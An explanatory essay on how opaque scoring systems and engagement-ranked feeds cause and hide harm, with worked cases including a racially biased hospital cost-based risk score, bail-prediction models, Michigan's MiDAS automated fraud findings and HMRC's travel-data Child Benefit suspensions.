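# How opaque scoring and engagement-optimising algorithms cause and conceal harm

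## What scoring systems and engagement feeds have in common

A scoring system is a rule or statistical model that turns data about a person into a number, which an institution uses to decide how to treat that person. Banks score borrowers, courts score defendants and welfare offices score claimants. A recommender algorithm is a program that chooses and orders the items each user of a service sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the next video on a streaming site. Both apply one rule to very many people and sort by a prediction, and the people affected can seldom see how the rule works. Critics have mostly written about the two separately, and the stakes do differ. A wrong score can cost someone a month's rent, while a bad feed wastes their time, at least at first.

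Benefit-fraud scoring is an ordinary example. In the United Kingdom, people who newly claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their regular payments begin. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. It estimates that between nothing and £60 million of that was lost to fraud and error, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its public record of the tool it uses to find fraudulent or incorrect requests. The tool is a machine-learning model, a program that derives its rule from past cases instead of following one that a person wrote. It classifies each new request as risky or not.

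The other example is the feed on a phone. Far more posts exist than anyone could read, so the platform has to choose which to show. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes four stages. Software removes posts that break the platform's rules, then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest this user. It scores each of these by how engaging it is likely to be, and finally reorders the list so that one author doesn't fill the screen. Engagement here means recorded user actions (clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time). The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

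### From data to action and back again

Both systems start from data. The UK score uses old claims and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. A feed uses a user's age, location and contacts, but Brown notes that it draws mostly on the user's past behaviour.

Somebody has to choose a target, the quantity the model will predict. A welfare office wants to know who is cheating, but it only has a list of people whom staff suspected or caught. A platform might like to know which posts its users will be glad to have read, but it only has a log of clicks. The model therefore predicts what is on record. This is a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a system predicts in place of the thing its users care about, and the two can differ greatly.

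Feed designers usually combine several proxy measures. The simplified formula that Brown reproduces multiplies the probability of a like by 1, of a comment by 3 and of a share by 10, and adds expected viewing time with a weight of 4. It subtracts points for a probable fake account (weight 6), low-quality news (7) or clickbait (10). As Brown points out, platforms therefore don't optimise for engagement alone, although they are often accused of it. Still, someone has to choose the weights, and different weights would produce a different feed.

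The system then makes a prediction about a new case, and the prediction triggers an action. Scoring systems usually need a threshold, a score above which the institution flags a person or acts against them. What happens to people above the threshold varies widely. In the UK, a caseworker reviews each flagged claim. In Michigan, a system called MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment-benefit fraud over two years with no human involved, and the state demanded repayment plus penalties of 400 percent. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that a later audit found 93 percent of the accusations were wrong, and that more than a thousand of the accused declared bankruptcy. Each wrong accusation was a false positive, meaning that the system flagged a person who did not have the property it was meant to detect. A feed acts more gently, by choosing where to place each item, which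 matters because people read the top of the screen and never reach the bottom of the list.

The action then creates new data, such as a caseworker's finding or a user's tap on the first post in the feed. If the designers train the next version of the model on this data, they create a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from. Later fraud records will show fraud mainly where the earlier model sent reviewers, because a claim that nobody reviewed yields no finding either way. Similarly, users can't click on a post that the feed left out.

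Every step in this chain can be opaque, meaning that affected people or outsiders cannot find out how a system produced an output, or that it produced one at all. For example, a claimant whose payment stalls may never learn that a score exists, and a user cannot see the posts that a feed left out.

### Why the systems look neutral

Scoring systems look fair partly because they apply one rule to everybody, and nobody gets a better deal by knowing the clerk. This is a real virtue, but a uniform rule can still put one group at a disadvantage. The family branch of the French welfare system, CNAF, runs a risk score over the data of more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores a month. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) lists low income, unemployment, and receipt of the minimum income or of disability benefits as factors that raise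 the score. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, is asking France's highest administrative court to ban the system, so it has an interest in emphasising these factors. The list may also describe an older model, since a court filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026) dates the current version to January 2026. Despite both caveats, the example shows how a rule that adds points for poverty can apply to everyone but raise only poor people's scores.

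Presenting the output as a number also helps conceal harm, because the score on a caseworker's screen shows none of the arguable decisions made several steps earlier about which target and weights to use and where to set the threshold.

The harm is also typically unintended. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked internal company documents in 2021, is among the firm's harshest critics. Yet she told senators, in a hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), "I don't think at any point Facebook set out to make a destructive platform". She said the harm arose because growth teams worked separately from the teams that dealt with it, and new growth projects regularly undid those teams' fixes. If she is right, good intentions are weak evidence of whether the outcome will be good or bad.

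So neutrality is best treated as a checkable claim about results. DWP's fairness analysis, published in July 2025, found that the model over-referred claimants aged 45 and above and people who were not UK nationals, and that these groups were more likely to have to provide extra evidence for their claims. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, from the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, reports the finding. The finding does not settle whether the disparity is unjust, because over-referral could have several causes and the burden of one extra request for documents is modest for some people and serious for others. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the nationality concern. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records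 the outcome as "No further action", which does not amount to a finding that the model is neutral.

### Pasquale, O'Neil and the Facebook documents

*The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015) covers both kinds of system in one argument. The title plays on two meanings of "black box", which can be a recorder, like the one in an aircraft, or a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. Pasquale, a legal scholar, argues that people now live with both. Companies record them in ever finer detail and turn the records into credit scores, search rankings and feeds by methods that the law protects as trade secrets. He compares the arrangement to a one-way mirror.

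Pasquale's second claim, which bears more directly on neutrality, is that managers "cloak contestable value judgments in the garb of 'science'", so that an opinion about what a worker or an article is worth looks like a measurement. Defenders of a search engine say its rankings reflect good-faith judgements of quality, and detractors say they hide self-interest. Pasquale concludes that nobody outside can tell who is right while the method stays secret. He accepts that some secrecy is warranted, but he defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility" because he sees it as largely a product of law and business choices, which people could change.

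Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, wrote the critique's best-known checklist in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (O'Neil, 2016). The book opens with the public schools of Washington, D.C., which fired 206 teachers at the end of the 2010–11 school year because their evaluation scores fell below a threshold. One of them, Sarah Wysocki, had excellent reviews from her principal and her pupils' parents, but half of her evaluation came from a "value-added" model, which estimated how much of the change in her pupils' test results was due to her. Teachers who asked how the model worked were told it was very complex. Wysocki suspected that her pupils had arrived with inflated scores from their previous school, where journalists later found a high level of erasures on the answer sheets. A district official called the erasures "suggestive" but maintained that she had been treated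 fairly.

From cases like this O'Neil draws three marks of a harmful model:

- Opacity: the people it rates cannot see how it works, or do not know it exists.
- Scale: it covers a large population, or could easily grow to.
- Damage: it works against the interests of many of the people it rates.

O'Neil criticises only some mathematical models. Baseball statistics easily pass her test because anyone can look up the numbers, the data concern the game itself, and modellers can find their errors in new results almost daily. The Washington model had no such correction, because once the district had fired a teacher, it could not learn whether the score had been right. O'Neil complains that the firings themselves were then taken as proof that the system worked.

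O'Neil's third mark is the weakest test of the three. She concedes that many people gain from these models, through cheaper loans or shorter sentences, but replies that the point is how many suffer. That is defensible as a moral stance, but it leaves out how many would have suffered under whatever the model replaced.

The Facebook documents gave critics internal records, where before they had argued from outside inference. Haugen gave thousands of pages to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and Congress received redacted copies. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report on them. WHYY's *The Facebook Papers* summarises what other newsrooms then found, including staff warnings to leadership about the company's effects on society and its inability to moderate content in many languages. At the Senate hearing, Haugen chiefly criticised engagement-based ranking,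 which orders items mainly by the engagement they are likely to produce. She said content that provokes an extreme reaction is more likely to get a click, a comment or a reshare. Facebook rejected the conclusion, and its head of global policy management said, "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety" (Fortune, 2021).

### The case for rules

None of this shows that people would do better without the systems. The alternative to a rule is usually someone's discretion, which also has a poor record. In many direct comparisons on fixed tasks, statistical models have made more accurate predictions than experienced professionals. O'Neil grants that models for predicting reoffending are "by many measures" an improvement, because they make sentences more consistent and less dependent on a judge's mood or prejudice. She also sees the logic of the Washington scheme, because a school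 administrator may be friends with a terrible teacher.

Rules are also easier to check, in principle. Unlike with a caseworker, an examiner can run the same file through a model twice, changing one entry the second time, to see whether the output changes. DWP could measure its referrals by age group partly because a model applies the same criteria every time, so any skew shows up in the counts.

O'Neil answers this with a 1997 Texas murder trial, at which a psychologist testified that being black made a defendant more likely to be dangerous. The testimony was repugnant, but it was on the transcript, so three years later the state's attorney general could find it and order new hearings for the prisoners affected. A defence lawyer would find no such record of an assumption hidden in a risk questionnaire. Both sides have a point, and they disagree less than it appears. A rule is easy to check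 for whoever holds it, but others can check it only if institutions give them access.

### What a claim of harm has to show

A system causes harm if some people are worse off than they would have been without it. An upsetting case, or even a very high error rate, is not enough on its own to show this, because the claim requires a comparison. The choice of comparison can change the answer.

Whether the UK score looks harmful depends on what it is compared with. The National Audit Office reports that DWP found its model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a randomly chosen control group. The model therefore catches more fraud than random checks would for each honest person it inconveniences. It may still inconvenience many people. If one request in twenty were fraudulent, a model three times as effective would still flag 17 honest claimants in every 20. The model also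 does worse than random checks on fairness between age groups, because random checks would fall on each group in proportion to its size and the model's do not. Compared with no checks at all, every false positive is an added burden. The comparison with a random sample doesn't show how the model performs against caseworkers who follow their instincts, which is probably the comparison most critics and defenders have in mind.

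Feeds raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg asked why, if social media were polarising societies, polarisation had risen in the United States while it stayed flat or fell in many countries with equally heavy use. The comparison counts against the idea that heavy use is enough to polarise a country, but it doesn't show that the feed had no effect in America. Countries differ in their parties, television and much else, and a feed might worsen a division in one country that barely exists in another.

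Random assignment allows better comparisons. A platform can give a randomly chosen group of users a chronological feed and leave the rest with the ranked one. If the two groups' attitudes later differ by more than chance would produce, the feed caused the difference. Institutions sometimes create similar comparisons unintentionally. American courts often assign bail cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are stricter than others. Researchers have used this variation to estimate that detention before trial itself makes a conviction more likely.

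The company that runs a feed, though, controls both access to its users and whether the algorithm is switched on. *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021) likened Facebook's regulators to a transport department that may watch cars drive down the highway but may not ride in one, pump up its wheels or crash-test it. Such a department could count crashes but would struggle to work out how many of them a different car would have avoided.

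## How a score can measure the wrong thing

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. The programmes pay for dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments, so places are scarce, and hospitals use commercial risk scores to help decide who gets one. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. Unlike most outside researchers, they had the scores, the data that went into them, the outcome the manufacturer had chosen to predict, and records of the patients' later health.

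The manufacturer had trained the model on insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and hospitals read the result as a measure of how much care the patient would need. Predicting spending seemed reasonable because sick people cost more on average, claims record costs for every insured patient, and hospitals partly wanted the programmes to save money. The Society of Actuaries also used accuracy in predicting cost to compare ten leading tools, including this one.

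The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment in the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses are unlikely to explain the gap.

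To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers ran a simulation. They replaced a White patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient from below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This is the study's best-known figure, and it's easy to overinterpret. The swaps only moved Black patients up, so a very sick White patient below the line stayed there. They also used each patient's actual health in the year being predicted, which isn't available when the score is calculated.

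### Accurate on cost, wrong on need

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. Write R for the score, H for health (the number of active chronic conditions) and C for the following year's cost. E[H | R, Black] then means the average number of conditions among Black patients with score R. A score that measures need equally well for both groups should satisfy

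E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

and a score that measures cost equally well should satisfy

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White].

Black and White patients with similar scores from the hospital's algorithm went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the score threshold for enrolment, Black patients had, on average, one more chronic illness than White patients.

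Both results can be true because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues could not say exactly why. They cite earlier research on difficulty getting to appointments because of transport, jobs and child care, on distrust of the health system, and on how doctors treat Black patients.

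An invented example shows how this produces the gap. Ruth and Carol both have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease, and each illness normally leads to $3,000 of care a year. Ruth lives near a clinic and has paid sick leave, so she costs $9,000. Carol loses wages whenever she sees a doctor, so she skips some appointments and costs $6,000. If nothing changes next year, a perfect cost model will score Ruth at $9,000 and Carol at $6,000. A hospital with a threshold of $9,000 will enrol Ruth and turn Carol away until she develops a fourth illness. More generally, if each illness adds b dollars and poor access takes off d dollars, a patient with poor access will have d/b more illnesses than a patient with good access and the same score. In this example, d/b is one.

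A more accurate model would not help Carol, because $6,000 is the right figure for her cost. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier abstract of the same research, attributes the fault to the choice of label (the researchers' term for the target), not to how it was measured. The model as it stood would suit an insurer forecasting its bills but not a hospital looking for its sickest patients, and a hospital that checked only the model's accuracy on cost would have found nothing wrong. Feeds that treat a click as a sign of value make a similar substitution, and critics of a welfare-fraud score in Amsterdam also disputed its label.

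### Why leaving out race does not help

The manufacturer had excluded race from the model's inputs, but the claims data still carried much of the same information. Black patients' spending went more to emergency visits and dialysis, and less to inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, so a detailed record of past care partly reveals who had easy access to it. Sex is even harder to hide, since a single claim for prenatal care reveals it. Data can also contain this information where no person would notice it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports that deep-learning systems can infer patients' self-reported race from several kinds of medical image with high accuracy, even after transformations that obscure the obvious anatomical explanations.

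Putting race back into the hospital's score would probably have changed little, because the score already predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. The score did not go wrong by inferring who was Black. In other settings, adding race could do harm. The US government pays private Medicare plans using a formula that predicts each member's spending, and *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) warns that adding marginalised groups as predictors can reinforce inequities in the data. If doctors have historically spent too little on a group, a formula that includes group membership can carry the shortfall into next year's payments.

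### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the label. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table gives the results for patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

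| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that switched from the first label to the third would capture about a quarter less of future spending and about 40 percent more illness. The Black share of the group would nearly double, to 26.7 percent. That figure is far below the simulated 46.5 percent, but it is probably the better guide to what a replacement score could achieve.

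The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the problem, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. That is an impressive result for a change of label, but the study did not follow patients to see whether the new label got more of them into a programme or made them healthier.

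Review by doctors, the safeguard institutions usually offer, did much less. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those the hospital enrolled. Picking patients at random within each band of the score would have given 18.3 percent, a difference well within chance, while picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 percent. The doctors could see each patient's records and claims, but the mix of patients they enrolled was mostly determined by the score.

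### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how hard it is for a model to learn the patterns in each group's data. Among patients labelled high-risk by cost, Black and White patients differed clearly on this measure. When the researchers labelled patients by chronic conditions instead, they detected no difference.

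Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the cost-based score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The predictions were accurate on average, at 1.35 conditions against 1.36 observed. But a third of the records belonged to a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier diagnoses, and the score under-predicted their illness by 0.78 conditions. It over-predicted illness in healthier groups. It also under-predicted Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. Part of that gap arose because Black patients were more often in the very sick group, where the score was too low for everyone. The rest was a gap between Black and White patients within the same group. When they trained a model on health instead, the overall gap was only 0.13.

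They also compared women with men. Their cost-trained model over-predicted the number of conditions by 0.73 more for women than for men, presumably because women's care cost more for the same number of illnesses. An auditor who checked only race would have missed this gap, which did not appear in the health-trained model. The data are a synthetic copy that the original researchers released to protect patients' privacy, so the study strengthens the explanation of the bias but adds no evidence from a second hospital.

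Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, tested a care-management model built by UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system. The model predicts unplanned hospital admissions and emergency visits rather than cost. In records on 114,311 patients, it still underestimated the probability of hospitalisation for African American, Hispanic, Asian American and Pacific Islander patients relative to White patients, and for people in poorer neighbourhoods. Unlike the model in the 2019 study, the UC Davis model was miscalibrated on the outcome it was meant to predict. Dropping cost as the target therefore doesn't guarantee a fair score.

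Even illness is hard to use as a target, because hospitals mostly know about it through diagnoses. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared diagnoses with blood tests from UK Biobank, a large British research project that tested its volunteers whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Among 186,449 participants, 19 percent of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range had no record of diabetes. For anaemia the figure was 62 percent. Some of these people had borderline results that a doctor might reasonably have left alone. Still, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23 to 29 percent fewer of the unrecorded cases than models trained on the blood tests.

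Doctors recorded anaemia more often in non-white and in poorer participants, even at similar severity, contrary to what the American study would suggest. For diabetes, training on blood tests raised the share of unrecorded cases found among non-white participants from 32 to 89 percent, but it did so by selecting 74 percent of non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis for testing, up from 26 percent. Under either model, about 3 in 100 of those selected had diabetes. Whether the extra testing is worthwhile depends on what a blood test costs and what early treatment achieves, neither of which the study could measure.

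Tests of other medical scores give mixed results. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* cites Dutch analyses in which SCORE2, Europe's heart-risk score, performed worse for poorer people and those of non-Dutch origin. *Preoperative Mortality Risk Prediction and Equity* reports that Black surgical patients in the high-risk group died within 30 days at almost three times the rate of White patients in that group, but the comparison rests on six deaths. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* found no significant racial difference in how well most pneumonia scores predicted death in hospital, and the one exception worked better for Black patients. Death is a much more direct measure of health than cost, but the pneumonia study mainly tested how well each score ranked patients within a racial group. A score can rank patients well in both groups and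 still underestimate the risk for one of them.

### Are human decisions any better?

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the hospital's score with better scores, not with doctors choosing patients unaided, so their study can't show that Black patients would have fared better without any score. Defenders of scoring make this point, and their best evidence comes from bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; journal version 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked whether a model could choose better than judges which defendants to jail before trial. Sendhil Mullainathan co-wrote both the bail study and the health study, and the two are compatible.

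Under New York law, bail judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict this risk from the current charge, criminal record and age, leaving out race. They had about 555,000 cases from 2008 to 2013 and set aside a fifth for testing. The judges had released 73.6 percent of defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released missed a court date.

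Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them, a difficulty that Kleinberg and colleagues call the selective labels problem. Because courts assign bail cases to judges almost at random, the researchers could start with the people whom lenient judges had released, use the model to choose additional people to jail, and compare the outcome with stricter judges' results. To estimate the effect of using the model to release people whom judges had jailed, they assumed that those people would behave like released defendants with similar records.

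On these assumptions, the model could cut missed court dates by 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or jail 42 percent fewer people with no rise in missed dates. The researchers call missed court dates "crime", which makes the result sound more dramatic than it is, though they estimate that re-arrests would also fall by 11 percent. They then tested the assumption least favourable to the model, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. More than half of the first gain remained, and a little under half of the second. In a separate set of felony cases from 40 large urban counties, the gains were smaller but still substantial.

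Inconsistency seems to explain much of the judges' poor performance. The researchers trained a model to imitate the judges' own decisions, with no information about how defendants later behaved. Following this model gave roughly half the improvement of following the full model. Judges apparently reacted to things in the courtroom, perhaps a defendant's manner, that helped little in predicting risk.

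The race-blind model did not reduce racial disparity by itself. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 90.1 percent of the people it would jail, compared with 88.9 percent under the judges. An adjusted model could match the judges' share, or go below it, and keep nearly all of the gain, but the adjustment had to use defendants' race, for instance by ranking each group separately. A court that forbids any use of race would also forbid this adjustment.

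These gains are simulated and assume that judges would always follow the model. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, judges who received statistical guidelines did change their decisions, which suggests that they would pay some attention to the model. Without a field trial, we don't know how much of the gain would remain after judges overrode some of its recommendations. The result also depends on bail being an unusually narrow decision, in which the law names one outcome and a court can record whether it happened. When sentencing, a judge also weighs deterrence, retribution and remorse, which the data do not measure. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a model could predict reoffending better than judges do without showing that any sentence was wrong.

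## How one rule multiplies errors across many people

An erratic judge can harm only the defendants they judge, but a mistake in a scoring rule is repeated for everyone with the same data. An institution can apply such a rule to its whole caseload overnight. At that scale, even a good rule produces many wrong results, even if there is no bias or bad data.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a welfare office runs a fraud model over 100,000 claims, of which 2 percent are fraudulent. That 2 percent is the base rate, the share of a population that has the property a model is meant to detect. The model flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and only 5 percent of the honest ones, so 1,800 flags are correct and 4,900 are wrong. About 27 percent of the flagged claims are fraudulent.

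More generally, write b for the base rate, c for the share of fraud the model catches and f for the share of honest claims it flags. Then

share of flags that are correct = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

When the base rate is low, 1 − b is far larger than b, so a small f can outweigh a large c. In the table, the model stays the same and only the base rate of fraud changes.

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
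|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 0.2% | 180 | 4,990 | 3% |

The model in the middle row is still useful, because a flagged claim is 13 times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim picked at random. That justifies having a caseworker look at the file, but not stopping someone's money. For half the flags to be correct, the office would have to cut f from 5 percent to about 1.8 percent while still catching as much fraud. This is difficult because raising the threshold usually lowers both f and the amount of fraud caught.

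The number of people harmed grows with the number of claims, even though the share of wrong flags stays the same. A caseworker with the same error rates who handled 500 claims a year would wrongly flag about 25 people.

### Michigan: from mismatch to penalty

Michigan's MiDAS, the unemployment system with the 400 percent penalties, treated a flag as a verdict. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, described how it worked between 2013 and August 2015. The court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The state's unemployment agency supplied the rules, which it called logic trees, and a contractor coded them. A case could run from start to finish without staff:

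1. MiDAS compared benefit claims with employers' wage records and opened a case when it found a discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days for people who had chosen electronic messages and 14 for those who used paper.
3. If no answer arrived in time, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud. It did the same if the claimant chose certain answers, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
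4. It issued notices demanding the overpaid benefit plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment with interest and then intercepted tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

Many of the discrepancies were artefacts of a formula. *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier ruling in the same litigation, explains that MiDAS spread a claimant's income for a quarter evenly across every week. Suppose Luis earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses his job, and truthfully reports no income for the other seven weeks of the quarter. His employer reports $7,800. MiDAS spreads this over 13 weeks, at $600 a week, so Luis appears to have hidden $600 in each week that he claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar method.

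A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have MiDAS only propose decisions, for an examiner to review, and to make clear on the questionnaire that a reply was required. The agency did neither. But CSG had also recommended the averaging, and it urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the consequences seemed too punitive. That reluctance had presumably protected some innocent people, a safeguard that was missing when MiDAS made the decisions.

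The early results could be mistaken for success. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold, and that penalties and newly identified fraud raised the agency's funds from about $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year. The agency had also planned to save money by cutting about a third of its staff.

Some of the people MiDAS accused had made errors in their claims. Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, had moved house, and the questionnaire and fraud notices went to her old address. The findings went through in batches, within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The state took $5,983.71 from her. She accepted that she had reported her wages wrongly but said it was a mistake, though she later signed a settlement with the agency admitting fraud. MiDAS was not programmed to assess intent, so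 it could not determine whether she had made a mistake or committed fraud.

### What the 93 percent covers

Both Gilman and Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*, apply the 93 percent error rate to all of MiDAS's accusations. That rate comes from a first review in 2016, which covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. Reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of the cases they examined (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The computer had decided these cases alone, according to the Associated Press (2017).

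The final review gave lower figures. The agency published them in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*.

| Cases | Number | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer only, final review (2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Begun by computer, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups in the final review | 62,784 | 70% |

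The agency did not explain why the number of computer-only cases had nearly doubled since the first review. The best figures for the error rate are 70 percent for the whole system and 85 percent for decisions made without staff. Neither figure includes the 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

The number of people is harder to establish. The final review covered 49,910 people, some with more than one case. SBAM, a Michigan business association, counted 43,928 findings overturned in that review, so at most that many people had a finding reversed. The usual figure of 40,000 wrongly accused probably comes from the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which gave 40,000 as the number of people whose cases were under review, not the number cleared. Charette's figure of "more than 34,000" people matches 85 percent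 of 40,195, but 40,195 is a count of cases.

"Wrong" also needs a qualification. The agency said that in most reversals the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. If so, MiDAS often identified a real debt but mislabelled it as fraud, a serious error because a fraud finding multiplied the debt by five. But the agency's account is hard to reconcile with its own progress report from three months earlier. That report covered a batch of cases with some staff involvement, and 72 percent of the reversals in it involved averaged wages, which are not good evidence of a debt.

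Staff involvement seems to have helped, since investigators' findings failed half as often. The comparison is imperfect, because the cases they received may have differed and staff could apply the same logic trees. People can also defer to a computer. Charette cites an automated system that rated American veterans' disabilities. Staff overrode only 2 percent of its 1.4 million ratings, although it was far more generous than human raters would have been.

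The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and began refunding $20.8 million in 2017. A separate $20 million settlement won final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that it covered only about 3,000 people. This was partly because only people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015 could claim, according to Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused*. That cut-off left out most of MiDAS's first year and a half.

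The courts did not always side with claimants. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a federal appeals court granted two agency supervisors immunity. It noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a right to appeal months or years before the state took anything from them, but it did not decide whether those notices met constitutional standards.

### Child benefit and the missing return flights

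Putting a person in charge of each decision does not always prevent errors like those of MiDAS. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, did so in 2025 and still suspended Child Benefit payments to about 14,400 eligible families. HMRC pays the benefit to 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the UK. To find parents who had moved abroad, it used a data-matching rule rather than a learned model. The Home Office compared HMRC's list of claimants with airline passenger records and identified anyone who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. HMRC staff then opened the enquiries and made the decisions.

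The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) has enough detail to show the base-rate problem in real data. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants to match against travel data. HMRC looked into 4,183 of the matches and judged 2,245 people ineligible. The other 1,938 matches were wrong. They were 46 percent of the matches HMRC looked into, even though the rule wrongly flagged just under 1 percent of the people not judged ineligible. The true share of wrong matches may be higher, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may have been eligible.

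This was a good result by the standards of fraud work, and HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025. It had planned to use experienced staff, who would first search payroll records for signs that a flagged parent was still working in Britain. Those staff were delayed, and HMRC thought the search too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. The travel data also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only afterwards. Parents who had travelled to European Economic Area countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC stopped payments in every case as soon as it opened the enquiry.

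The records were a poor guide to where people lived because they showed who intended to fly. A parent who cancelled a trip because of illness could appear to have left the country, and a parent who flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned. HMRC opened 219 new enquiries in the first week and 5,240 in one week of October, and had suspended 23,794 claims before it stopped.

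By late July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of these families as eligible and 9,300, or 39 percent, as ineligible, according to its chief executive's letter to Parliament (Marks, 2026). The National Audit Office's press summary mentions only "over 8000" eligible claimants, apparently because it leaves out 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored after a late payroll check. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* put the number at more than 17,000 before the National Audit Office had reported. Early figures exaggerated the error rate because HMRC cleared eligible families first. In November, only 8 percent of closed cases were ineligible.

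Errors were also more common in Northern Ireland, though nobody had designed the rule to single out families there. Of the 826 Northern Irish families under enquiry, 744 (90 percent) were eligible, compared with 61 percent overall. People there can fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across a border with no passenger records.

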